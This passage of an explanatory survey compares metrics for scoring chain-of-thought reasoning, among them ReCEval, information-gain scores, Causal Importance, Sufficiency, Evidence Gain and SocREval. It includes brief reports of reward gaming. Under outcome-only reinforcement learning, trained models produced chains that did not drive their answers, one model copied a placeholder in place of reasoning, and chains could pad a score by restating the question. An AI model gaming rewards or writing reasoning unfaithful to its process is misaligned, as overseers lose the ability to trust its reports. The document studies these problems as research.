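People often leave out premises that a reader can fill in, and the strict score penalises this. "The shop sells 5 boxes, so 7 remain" is reasonable if the question has already given the starting total of 12, but the stated premise alone does not imply the conclusion. Prasad and colleagues therefore add a looser version, which measures how much easier the premises make it to predict the conclusion. This version uses pointwise V-information, which Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) defined in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*.

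The V stands for a family of models, and V-information is the information that those models can actually use. Encrypting a restaurant review shows why this differs from ordinary information. The encrypted text still determines whether the review is positive, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a typical language model can no longer tell. To measure usable information, researchers train two copies of a model to predict a text y. The copy g receives another text x as input, and the copy g′ receives nothing. The pointwise V-information from x to y is

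PVI(x → y) = log₂ g(y given x) − log₂ g′(y)

With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and each bit means that x doubles the probability of y. Suppose the model gives "7 boxes remain" a probability of 0.02 without the premises and 0.32 with them. The premises make the conclusion 16 times as likely, so the score is 4 bits. If the premises lower the probability of "9 boxes remain" from 0.02 to 0.01, that conclusion's score is −1 bit.

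A high V-information value shows that a conclusion is easy to predict from the premises, but the conclusion may not follow from them. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the measure to find examples that are hard for a given model, and Lee and Hockenmaier point out that it directly corresponds to utility. ReCEval also uses it to measure validity, so a familiar but false conclusion could score well.

### Correctness across steps

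The third score looks for conflicts with earlier text:

consistency of a step = 1 − highest probability that its conclusion contradicts the question or an earlier conclusion

This combines ROSCOE's Self-Consistency and Source-Consistency, but compares conclusions only. Like them, it penalises chains that correct themselves.

Both kinds of check can miss a false premise. Suppose a chain establishes that 7 boxes remain, then continues, "The 9 remaining boxes hold 8 pencils each, so 72 pencils remain." The conclusion follows from the premises, so the strict score is high. The consistency score compares the conclusion, "72 pencils remain," with "7 boxes remain" and the sentences of the question, so no formula directly compares the 9 with the 7. An entailment model that doesn't do the multiplication may find no contradiction.

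### Information gain

Informativeness uses a version of pointwise V-information that takes the previous steps into account:

gain of a step = log₂ P(answer given the steps so far, including this one) − log₂ P(answer given only the earlier steps)

The answer here is the one the chain gives, right or wrong. The next table shows a worked example of a three-step chain.

| Text the model has read | Probability of the answer | Gain of the latest step |
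|---|---|---|
| No steps | 0.10 | – |
| Step 1 | 0.40 | log₂(0.40/0.10) = 2 bits |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.80 | log₂(0.80/0.40) = 1 bit |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.80 | log₂(0.80/0.80) = 0 bits |

For each of the four scores, ReCEval gives a chain the value of its worst step, so this chain gets 0 for informativeness even though its steps add 3 bits in total. Deleting step 3 would raise the score to 1, and so would joining steps 2 and 3 into one sentence without changing the content.

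The rule can also favour chains that leave out working. If the chain skipped step 1 and went straight to the claim in step 2, and the probability still rose from 0.10 to 0.80, that step would gain log₂(0.80/0.10) = 3 bits. The chain would then score 3, higher than the version that shows its working.

Prasad and colleagues depart from this simple calculation in two ways. They average the log-probability over every token of the answer text, which for GSM8K is the whole question followed by the answer. In a text of 30 tokens, doubling the probability of a one-token answer raises the average by only 1/30 of a bit. A step that repeats the question's wording could therefore raise the average more than the step that works out the number. They also let the model read only the two steps before the current one, because this gave slightly better results than using all the earlier steps. A step that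 repeats something from further back could then look new.

Simply stating the answer also produces a large gain, because ReCEval's formula omits a comparison used in *REV* (2022), the source of the method. In that paper, Chen, Brahman and colleagues score explanations of a given answer. They compare each explanation with an empty one that only joins the question and the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", so that restating the answer does not raise the score.

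In *RORA* (2024), Jiang, Lu and colleagues measured how much this matters on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. Plain conditional V-information gave the human-written supporting facts a score of 0.121 and a sentence that only stated the answer 0.673. They then trained a scorer to ignore wording that gives the answer away, and it gave the facts 0.115 and the stated answer 0.038. Without such a correction, "56 pencils remain" in chain D could have a large gain even though the chain derives nothing.

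### Results on inserted errors

Prasad and colleagues first tested ReCEval on EntailmentBank, but they introduced errors differently from the ROSCOE tests. EntailmentBank chains copy facts from the question, and the ROSCOE tests often corrupted one of these copies. A similarity score can catch such an error simply because the sentence no longer matches the fact in the question. Prasad and colleagues altered only the intermediate conclusions, which the question does not contain. They took the false or irrelevant sentences from distractors supplied with the same problem, so that the vocabulary would still fit.

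In one chain, the premises are that moons orbit planets and that Earth is a planet, and the conclusion is that the moon orbits Earth. The intact chain scores 0.86 on a ROSCOE similarity metric and 0.91 on ReCEval. Negating the copied premise that Earth is a planet lowers the scores to 0.24 and 0.21, respectively. Negating the conclusion instead lowers ReCEval's score to 0.25, but ROSCOE's only to 0.67.

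The next table gives Somers' D for the best reference-free ROSCOE family and the best ReCEval score on these harder chains.

| Inserted error | ROSCOE | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: a distractor replaces a conclusion | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Negation: a conclusion becomes its opposite | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Swap: a conclusion trades places with a premise | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Repetition: a step appears twice, word for word | 0.83 | 0.66 |
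| Paraphrase: a step appears again in other words | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Redundancy: an extra sentence is true but irrelevant | 0.54 | 0.67 |

On hallucinations, ReCEval puts nearly 95% of pairs in the right order, compared with 81% for ROSCOE. The harder test also shows how much ROSCOE had relied on copied sentences. Its alignment family detects negation with a D of 0.92 on the original damaged chains, but only 0.40 on the new ones. The 0.82 in the table comes from ROSCOE's entailment-based family.

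Swaps are still hard for both. A D of 0.39 means about 70% of pairs are in the right order. A swapped step might say, "The moon orbits Earth and Earth is a planet, so moons orbit planets." Every claim is true and on topic, and only the direction of the argument is wrong. Detecting this error requires judging whether the premises support the conclusion separately from whether the claims are true, which is what a score for correct reasoning most needs to do.

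ReCEval's correctness results in that table are the best of three scores, and no single score achieves them all.

| Correctness score | Hallucination | Negation | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a step, strict (entailment) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Within a step, loose (V-information) | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Across steps (no contradiction) | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

The looser score is the best at detecting hallucinations but barely detects negation. This is probably because "the moon does not orbit Earth" shares most of its words with the correct conclusion, and averaging over the tokens dilutes the effect of the "not". The strict score is the best choice for someone who doesn't know which errors to expect, though its lead over ROSCOE on hallucinations is much smaller, at 0.71 against 0.62.

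### Results on human-rated chains

For natural errors, Prasad and colleagues reused the GSM8K and DROP chains that experts had labelled for ROSCOE. These are the results for GSM8K.

| What the experts rated or marked | ROSCOE | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Overall coherence (1 to 5) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Factuality errors | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Logical errors | 0.22 | 0.25 |
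| Commonsense errors | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Redundancy | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Arithmetic errors | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.98 | 0.87 |

ReCEval is slightly ahead on most rows. For overall quality, it puts 68% of pairs in the right order, up from 64%, assuming no scores tie. With 200 chains, some of that difference could be chance. The rows for hallucination, arithmetic and repetition provide little evidence, because very few chains have those errors.

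The ROSCOE figures here also come only from the embeddings that Golovneva and colleagues trained on damaged chains. With other embeddings, ROSCOE did better than ReCEval on commonsense errors and redundancy.

Missing steps, the most common error in these chains, do not appear in the table. Prasad and colleagues also left them out of their tests on inserted errors because they considered them hard to judge without a reference. This omission is serious because ReCEval scores chains as proofs, and a proof with a missing step does not support its conclusion.

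The four ReCEval scores are supposed to measure different things, but their correlations with overall quality are similar: 0.36 for the strict score, 0.34 for the looser one, 0.32 for consistency and 0.30 for information gain. Information gain also has a D of 0.26 for factuality errors, which it was not designed to detect. Natural chains often have several faults at once, so a score can correlate with one fault because it detects another in the same chain.

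On DROP, ReCEval's correlation with overall quality is 0.22, compared with 0.20 for ROSCOE. Fewer than a fifth of the DROP chains have more than one step, so it barely tests the consistency score.

Nandi and colleagues also included ReCEval in their 2026 tests. Its D with their experts' ratings was 0.26 on StrategyQA, slightly better than the 0.23 of the score they were promoting, but 0.05 on GSM8K and −0.02 on both EntailmentBank and ProofWriter. On their chains with newly inserted errors, D was below 0.05 for all five models that wrote the chains. These results suggest that users cannot count on a D of 0.36 on GSM8K with other chains and raters. They do not show that the original results were wrong, because Nandi and colleagues used a different entailment model from Prasad and colleagues, and the rated chains contained little bad reasoning to find.

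### What the scores depend on

Prasad and colleagues varied the parts of ReCEval one at a time on EntailmentBank's development set, whose chains are separate from those in the main test. The results depend heavily on how well the program identifies premises and conclusions. The next table compares the strict score using units identified automatically with the strict score using units from EntailmentBank's human annotations.

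| Units | Hallucination | Negation | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Human-annotated | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.54 |

Besides splitting sentences cleanly, the annotations record which facts each conclusion rests on, including facts from earlier steps, and leave out irrelevant ones. Part of the gap therefore comes from knowing the argument's structure, which a scorer has to infer for new chains.

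Results also depend on step length. For swaps, D is 0.38 when each sentence counts as a step, 0.28 when each unit does, and 0.13 when the whole chain is a single step. Treating the chain as one step checks only its final conclusion, which gives worse results on all three correctness errors. Comparing a conclusion with all earlier ones, instead of just the previous one, raises the consistency score's D for negation from 0.79 to 0.90. Results can also vary between sets of chains from the same source. The consistency score's D for hallucinations is 0.14 on the development set and 0.45 on the test set.

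Replacing the underlying models changes the results less. Prasad and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to rate entailment from 0 to 1 on 50 chains. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.86 for hallucination, 0.91 for negation and 0.38 for swaps, close to the specialised models' 0.89, 0.88 and 0.39. For information gain, without extra training, LLaMA-7B, a general language model from Meta, did as well as a smaller model trained on EntailmentBank chains. Its D was between 0.68 and 0.70 for the three kinds of padding. The score can therefore be used where there are no human-written chains to train on.

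Prasad and colleagues also tested whether every step of a good chain brings the answer closer. They counted the chains in which every step, or every run of two or three consecutive steps, had a positive gain.

| Chains | Every step | Every two steps | Every three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 72.7% | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| With a repeated step | 36.4% | 69.4% | 80.7% |
| With a paraphrased step | 35.3% | 70.5% | 81.4% |
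| With an irrelevant step | 38.6% | 73.4% | 82.8% |

Human-written chains pass the single-step test about twice as often as padded ones, so the gain detects padding. But a filter that rejects any chain with a zero or negative gain would lose 27.3% of the human-written chains and keep 35% to 39% of the padded ones, for a balanced accuracy between 67% and 69%. More than a third of the chains with a word-for-word repetition pass, although an exact copy adds no information. Testing longer runs of steps keeps more of the good chains, but also most of the padded ones. As with the worst-step rule in general, the single-step test rejects more good chains as chains get longer.

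### Arithmetic and outside knowledge

Prasad and colleagues say that ReCEval is not designed to find arithmetic errors and that a calculator could handle them better. In the pencil problem, for example, an entailment model would have to multiply 7 by 8 to reject "7 boxes hold 8 pencils each, so 54 pencils remain". On GSM8K, the three correctness scores have a D between 0.10 and 0.24 for arithmetic errors, and none of these results is statistically significant.

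The method also assumes that the question and the chain contain all the knowledge a step needs. EntailmentBank fits this assumption because it supplies the relevant facts. Elsewhere, the scores depend on what the underlying models have learned. If the question says "a dozen boxes", an entailment model can judge "7 boxes remain" only if it has learned that a dozen is 12. Prasad and colleagues warn that the current scores may not handle inferences that require a lot of unstated knowledge.

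ReCEval also notes that information gains can differ greatly between problems. A fixed cut-off would therefore have the same weakness as ROSCOE's, but comparing several chains for the same problem avoids it.

### Choosing among sampled chains

Prasad and colleagues tested this use with FLAN-T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. The model wrote 20 chains for each GSM8K test problem, with some randomness so that they would differ. The researchers ranked the chains on each score and selected the one with the lowest sum of ranks. For example, they would select a chain ranked 3rd and 2nd over one ranked 1st and 6th.

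| Method | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| One chain, most probable token each time | 17.3% |
| 20 chains, ROSCOE alignment and similarity | 17.8% |
| 20 chains, ROSCOE repetition scores | 18.6% |
| 20 chains, ROSCOE logical inference | 19.0% |
| 20 chains, ReCEval informativeness | 18.7% |
| 20 chains, ReCEval correctness | 19.6% |
| 20 chains, both ReCEval properties | 20.5% |

ReCEval's two properties work better together than alone, so they appear to capture partly different information. Together they add 32 correct answers per 1,000 problems, but this requires 20 times as many chains and is only 15 more than the best ROSCOE setting adds.

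The more often at least one of the 20 chains had the right answer, the poorer this result is. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues note in *Majority of the Bests* (2025) that picking the best-scoring attempt is often nearly perfect when the scores are perfect, but gets drastically worse when they are not. If FLAN-T5 found the right answer at least once on half of the problems, a perfect selector would get 50%, and ReCEval would have captured about a tenth of the possible improvement. If the model found it on only a quarter of the problems, ReCEval would have captured about two fifths.

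The test counts final answers, so it gives only indirect evidence about steps. When accuracy rises slightly, the reasoning in the selected chains could have improved by more than that, or not at all. Finding out would require labeling the steps of those chains. The expert ratings are more direct evidence of whether ReCEval tracks sound reasoning, and they show a weak relationship.

The comparison also lacks an important baseline, taking the most frequent answer and ignoring the steps. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reports that this vote scored 74.4% on GSM8K with 40 chains from PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model. Combining answers from 40 different sets of prompts scored 58.9%.

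*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple mathematical justification for voting. If each chain is independently right with a probability above one half, the chance that most chains are right approaches 1 as their number grows. At a probability of 0.6, five chains give a correct majority 68% of the time. FLAN-T5 is right far less than half the time on average, so this guarantee does not cover most problems. Voting can still work if the wrong answers are scattered. For example, if 4 of 20 chains produce the correct answer, 56, and no wrong answer appears more than 3 times, 56 wins. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that voting may fail when the model is more likely to produce wrong answers.

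A method that scores the steps should be able to beat majority voting, which uses only the final answers, at least when the most common answer is wrong. Without a comparison to voting, ReCEval's 20.5% doesn't show that scoring the steps was worth the effort. Voting is hard to beat even for scorers trained on large amounts of data. *TrajSelector* (2025) reports that its trained step scorer beat voting by an average of 4.61 percentage points with 32 chains per problem. The scorer beat other methods based on process reward models by 4.31 to 12.21 points, so the best of those methods was only 0.3 points ahead of voting and the worst was 7.6 points behind.

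Scores can also be combined with votes. Rakhsha and colleagues repeatedly resample the set of chains, take the answer of the best-scoring chain in each sample, and return the most common answer. This beat taking the best-scoring chain overall in 25 of 30 experiments with reward models. Self-Check needs no separately trained scorer. A language model checks the steps of each chain, and the resulting confidence determines how much that chain's vote counts.

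## Measuring how much each step helps to reach the answer

ReCEval's information gain measures how much a step helps to predict the chain's own answer, so a false step that leads straight to a wrong answer can score well. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, used the true answer as the target instead. They assume that every correct step makes the true answer easier to predict. If a step doesn't improve the prediction, they take this as a sign that the step is wrong or irrelevant.

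### Predicting the true answer from part of a chain

The method trains a second language model, the supervisor, to predict the true answer directly from an unfinished chain. Each chain provides several training examples, cut off at different points. Chain C of the pencil problem (12 − 5 = 7; 7 × 8 = 54) would provide three: the question alone, the question with the subtraction, and the question with both steps. The target is 56 in all three, even though the chain ends with 54.

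The trained supervisor then gives the true answer a probability before and after each step:

gain of a step = log P(true answer given the question and the steps so far, including this one) − log P(true answer given the question and only the earlier steps)

The log-probability is averaged over the answer's tokens. A step counts as wrong if its gain falls below a cut-off, which Ton and colleagues chose using separate data. Averaging the gains over many chains also shows which operations a model cannot perform, such as multiplication. This requires sorting the steps by operation, which they had GPT-4 do for word problems.

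The paper's main theorem applies when a model reaches a step that requires an operation it never learned. Under the theorem's assumptions, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the true answer, so later steps can get a low score even if they are valid. In one example, Llama-3-8B had to compute 3x, 2y and their sum for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. It wrote 153,770 for 3x instead of 153,870. It then correctly added 153,770 and 181,436 to get 335,206, but this valid step brought the chain no closer to the true answer, 335,306.

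When a metric scores each step by how much it helps to reach the answer, a mistake that the model later corrects should lower the score less than it does under ROSCOE's Self-Consistency. The mistaken steps should have a gain of zero or less, but the steps after the correction should have positive gains again.

### The chain's own answer or the true answer

Chain C shows why the target matters. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

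| Text the predictor has read | P(54), the chain's answer | Gain | P(56), the true answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.01 | – | 0.10 | – |
| … and 12 − 5 = 7 | 0.02 | 1 bit | 0.80 | 3 bits |
| … and 7 × 8 = 54 | 0.64 | 5 bits | 0.025 | −5 bits |

The false multiplication is the best step in the chain if the target is 54 and the worst if the target is 56.

The method needs no step labels, but it is not reference-free, because it needs the true answer both to train the supervisor and to score a new chain. A developer can use it to find where a model goes wrong on problems with known answers, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to trust an answer that nobody has checked. Since the answer key alone is enough to detect a wrong answer, the method is worth using only if it finds the faulty step.

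### Tests with planted and predictable errors

Ton and colleagues compared their score with two others that need final answers but no step labels. Their version of an outcome reward model estimates, from an unfinished chain, the probability that the final answer will be right. A step is flagged if this estimate drops sharply after it. Math-Shepherd scores each step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer.

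In the simplest of the three tests, a program wrote the chains instead of a language model. It applied five operations in turn to a list of five numbers and sometimes performed one of them wrongly. In the hardest version, the third operation failed exactly when one of the numbers produced by the second was above 150. In the arithmetic test, Llama-3-8B worked with random values of x and y below 100,000. It computed 3x correctly 80% of the time, 2y 98% of the time and 3x + 2y 42% of the time.

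For the word-problem test, GPT-4 wrote solutions to GSM8K problems, then rewrote those containing a multiplication so that both the multiplication and the final answer were wrong. Ton and colleagues filtered the solutions so that every failed one contained both a multiplication and a subtraction, while successful ones contained neither. They left out Math-Shepherd because it could not work under these conditions.

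| Test | Score | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists, hardest version | Information gain | 98% | 6% | 0.96 |
| | Outcome reward model | 98% | 54% | 0.72 |
| | Math-Shepherd | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic | Information gain | 51% | 2% | 0.75 |
| | Outcome reward model | 10% | 7% | 0.52 |
| | Math-Shepherd | 99% | 86% | 0.57 |
| Altered GSM8K | Information gain | 95% | 62% | 0.67 |
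| | Outcome reward model | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

The other two scores do badly because they predict whether the model will succeed. In the number-list test, a number above 150 after the second operation is enough to predict that the chain will fail, so the outcome reward model wrongly flags the second operation when the error is in the third. Math-Shepherd's continuations all fail from the start, so it flags every step. Llama's arithmetic mistakes were also predictable from the question, since most occurred when one of x and y was large and the other small. The outcome reward model's average estimate was 0.24 after all three steps. Information gain was 0.67 for 3x, 0.24 for 2y and 0.027 for the sum, so the lowest score correctly identifies the sum as the operation that fails most often.

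Ton and colleagues designed the GSM8K test and the hardest number-list test to target this weakness. When errors in the number lists occurred at random, the other two scores also mostly identified the right step.

Information gain is also much better at identifying which operations a model gets wrong than at judging single steps. It missed about half of the wrong steps in the arithmetic test. On GSM8K, the average gain was close to 1 for addition, subtraction and division and only 0.026 for multiplication, but the score still flagged 62% of the correct steps as wrong.

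Part of the reason may be that each subtraction appears in a chain with a false multiplication. In one problem, Julie reads 12 pages of a 120-page book one day and twice as many the next, and the task is to find half the number of pages left. In the altered chain, 12 × 2 is given as 46, adding 12 gives 58, and subtracting 58 from 120 gives 62. The subtraction is correct, but it does not help to find the true answer, 42. Subtraction nevertheless had the highest average gain of the four operations, 1.06. Under the theorem, this is possible only if many of the subtractions came before the multiplication.

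### A useful step is not always a valid one

Suppose the supervisor gives 56 a probability of 0.20 after reading the pencil question. Here are two steps that a model might write next:

| Step | Is it valid? | Probability of 56 afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Half of 12 boxes is 6 boxes" | Yes | 0.20 | 0 bits |
| "8 − 1 = 7, so 7 boxes remain" | No | 0.80 | 2 bits |

The second step's conclusion is true, but its calculation has nothing to do with how many boxes remain. A supervisor can still use the 7. No cut-off on the gain can accept the valid step and reject the invalid one.

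Human labels show the same problem. Ton and colleagues scored chains from PRM800K, a dataset of competition-mathematics solutions in which people marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. A neutral step contains no error but contributes little. The average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for incorrect ones and −0.011 for neutral ones. Correct steps scored highest, but incorrect steps still made the true answer easier to predict on average, and they scored higher than neutral ones.

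A wrong step can help by revealing the right method or by containing a number that is nearly right, such as 153,770 in place of 153,870. The score is therefore closer to a measure of informativeness than of validity. Its false-alarm rate on PRM800K was 37%, compared with 18% for the outcome reward model. Both rates depend on the cut-off, so they don't establish which score is better, but they show that the score's advantage in the planted tests does not carry over to false alarms on natural chains.

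The hardest test of the assumption would be chains that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and these experiments contain few of them. They made up only 1.2% of the samples in the arithmetic test. The number lists had none, and every false multiplication in the altered GSM8K chains led to a wrong answer. Ton and colleagues expect a wrong step to have no gain even when the final answer is right, but they also warn that lucky answers could make the score misleading for individual chains.

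### Measuring confidence without the answer key

*Think or Not?* (2025) describes a step score that works without the true answer. It starts with a set of candidate answers and the probability P that the model gives each one after reading the steps so far. For multiple-choice questions, the candidates are the options. For open questions, a search finds the model's five most probable answers. The spread of the probabilities is their entropy:

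entropy = −(sum over the candidates of P × log P)

gain of a step = entropy before the step − entropy after it

Entropy is high when the model is undecided and zero when it is certain, so the gain measures how much a step increases the model's confidence, which can be in a wrong answer. Suppose that after "12 − 5 = 7" the model gives the answers 56 and 54 a probability of 0.5 each, for an entropy of 1 bit. If the next step is "7 × 8 = 56", the probabilities might become 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. If the next step is instead the false "7 × 8 = 54", they might become 0.1 and 0.9, which gives the same gain.

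The paper also defines a gain towards the correct option, which does need the key. As printed, the formula has its sign reversed:

printed gain = log (P(correct answer) before the step / P(correct answer) after the step)

In the example, this gives −0.85 bits for the true multiplication and 2.32 bits for the false one. Swapping the two probabilities gives 0.85 and −2.32, as intended. The mistake does not affect the paper's main findings about steps, which come from plots of entropy and of the correct answer's probability.

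Those plots follow QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, through its chains of reasoning. In chains that reached the right answer, entropy fell and confidence in the answer rose as the reasoning progressed, but each further step contributed less. The model was also more confident from the start on questions it went on to answer correctly, especially in tests of general and specialist knowledge. This points to a limit on all scores of this kind. If the predictor already gives the right answer a high probability before the first step, even a perfect proof will have a gain near zero. The small GPT-2 supervisor that Ton and colleagues used for word problems is less prone to this problem.

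A negative gain does not mean a step is bad either. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, entropy first rose and then fell. The paper suggests this is because early steps make the model consider more possibilities and reduce its overconfidence.

Since later steps often added little, the researchers tried stopping the model once its entropy was low enough. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, this reduced QwQ-32B's average output from 14,596 to 4,634 tokens. Accuracy was 71.33%, compared with 70.67% without early stopping. Across all six benchmarks, output fell by about half and average accuracy rose slightly. With looser settings, the model stopped too soon on ProntoQA, and accuracy fell from 99.96% to 71.60%. Many of the removed steps may be valid checks of a result the model already has, so low entropy gain is better evidence that a step is unnecessary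 than that it is wrong.

*Think or Not?* also reports that longer chains on GSM8K drift further from human solutions, and that chains with wrong answers drift the most. It measures this drift with InfoBias, which estimates how strongly a model's chains depend statistically on reworded human solutions, then divides by the length of the chain. If two chains had the same total dependence, the longer one would look worse, so some of the trend may come from this division. Harder questions could also cause both longer chains and more wrong answers.

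### Causal Importance and Sufficiency

If a model is confident of its answer before it starts reasoning, its chain may have little to do with that answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) measures this with two scores for whole chains. Causal Importance measures whether the model's answer depends on the chain, given the question. Sufficiency measures whether the chain alone determines the answer, without the question.

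To compute Causal Importance, the researchers cut the chain off after each token and make the model answer immediately. They compare the probability of its original answer at that point with the probability after the full chain:

Causal Importance = average over all cut-off points of JS(probability after the partial chain, probability after the full chain)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two equal probabilities and grows as they move apart, reaching 0.53 bits for 0.1 and 0.9. If the answer's probability is 0.1 during the first half of the chain and 0.9 during the second half, Causal Importance is about 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token, Causal Importance is 0.

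This test measures whether the steps are faithful to the model's process, regardless of whether they are correct, and it requires the model's probabilities as well as the text. A model that recalls 56 and then writes chain A without using it to reach the answer gets a score near 0, although every step is right. A model that works through chain C to reach 54 gets a high score.

To score Sufficiency, a program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the chain. A second model, gpt-4o-mini, then uses the chain to produce an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this test permissive, since a chain can pass without containing every necessary step. Chain C could also pass, even though its answer of 54 is wrong. With the 54 removed, it reads "12 − 5 = 7; 7 × 8 =", and gpt-4o-mini would probably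 fill in 56 both times. The score would then be 1, because the formula compares the two answers with each other and not with the chain's 54.

The researchers used these scores to study reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for correct final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise. Causal Importance fell on 19 of them and Sufficiency fell on 17. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In an extreme case, a small Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up copying the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions instead of writing any reasoning.

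The scores probably fell because the models did not need to write out their reasoning on many of these tasks. The researchers repeated the training with models that had to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that answered directly were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the models that wrote out their reasoning were 18 points more accurate. However, both scores rose when the researchers trained on the hardest level of the MATH problems, with Causal Importance going from 0.23 to 0.51 and Sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 as accuracy rose from 11% to 56%.

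They tested two remedies. One was to train the model on a few worked solutions from o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, before the reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, 64 solutions were enough to raise the final Causal Importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4 and the final Sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. With enough solutions, final accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

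The other remedy was to add one of the two scores to the reward. This raised the chosen score and generally the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its Sufficiency score by copying the question into its chain, as Chain D does. A reader could work out 56 from the facts it repeats. Yu and colleagues therefore also computed a stricter score after deleting restatements of the question, and it rose as well. According to gpt-4o-mini, the trained chains contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations, but this does not show that the calculations were right.

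### Evidence Gain: chains as examples for other problems

A good solution to one problem may also help a model to solve others. Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, turn this idea into a score for whole chains. They take a set of other problems with good reference solutions and measure how much easier those solutions are to predict when the model has first read the chain:

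Evidence Gain = average over the other problems of [log P(reference solution given the chain and its question, then the other problem) − log P(reference solution given the other problem alone)]

Scoring a chain requires a collection of good solutions to similar problems, but not a solution to the problem itself. To get 100 such solutions, Mei and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 solve the problems and kept its polished final explanations. Computing the score for about 12,000 chains took roughly 80 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

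They tested the score on 12,251 chains from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 16,910 from one with 7 billion. All the chains had reached the correct answer, so the score could not succeed merely by detecting wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as a judge, rated each chain from 1 to 5 overall and on eight dimensions. Four human experts rated 100 of the chains by the same rules, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.74 with the judge's, about the same as with each other's.

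The rank correlation between Evidence Gain and the overall rating was 0.405 for the smaller model and 0.444 for the larger one. The model's own confidence in its chain, measured by log-probability, reached only 0.129 and 0.178. Agreement with the majority answer did worse still. The correlations with the separate dimensions, computed for the smaller model, ranged from 0.27 to 0.45. These are the four that the paper discusses in detail:

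| Dimension | Correlation with Evidence Gain | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 2.99 |
| Relevance | 0.43 | 3.66 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 0.32 | 4.57 |
| Completeness | 0.27 | 3.99 |

Mei and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to the choice of chains. A chain that reaches the right answer usually contains the necessary steps, so most chains get high completeness ratings, with little variation to detect. This explanation is plausible but does not fit the whole table. The ratings for whether the answer follows from the reasoning are closest to the maximum of 5, yet Evidence Gain correlates better with them than with completeness.

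Another possible explanation is that a tidy chain could make the reference solutions easier to predict through its style alone, because those solutions are tidy final write-ups. The judge's instructions also reward tidiness by treating phrases such as "wait" and "let me try again" as warning signs. A chain can skip a necessary step and still be clear and well organised. Evidence Gain appears least able to detect missing steps, which are the most common fault in ROSCOE's expert-labelled chains.

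## SocREval and later language-model judges of reasoning

A language-model judge can be given a description of good reasoning in ordinary words, so it needs no embeddings or entailment probabilities. *SOCREVAL* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to give a whole chain one rating from 1 to 5. The method is reference-free and needs no training on human-written chains, although its prompt includes one rated example to show the format.

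### Three additions to a plain prompt

Under the plain prompt, the language model rates whether a response answers the question "in a well-justified manner", from 1 ("incomprehensible and wrong") to 5 ("clear and correct"). SocREval adds three instructions, which He and colleagues named after techniques Socrates used.

| Strategy | What GPT-4 has to do |
|---|---|
| Definition | Consider both the explanation and the answer |
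| Dialectic | Write its own solution before rating the chain |
| Maieutics | Analyse the chain in words before rating it |

The full version uses all three. For chain C of the pencil problem, which ends with 7 × 8 = 54, GPT-4 would first solve the problem itself and get 56. It would then analyze the chain in light of its own solution and give a rating. This costs about twice as much as the plain prompt.

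Under the definition strategy, the judge rates the answer as well as the reasoning. SocREval therefore combines reasoning quality and answer correctness in a single score.

### Agreement with expert ratings

He and colleagues tested the judge on four of the datasets that experts had rated for ROSCOE. The table gives Somers' D correlations with the experts' overall ratings. The last two rows each give results for the full version with one instruction removed.

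| Score | GSM8K | ESNLI | DROP | CosmosQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, reference-free | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| ROSCOE, with a human-written solution | 0.81 | 0.43 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with definition | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 with analysis | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 with its own solution | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
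| SocREval (all three) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| SocREval without analysis | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
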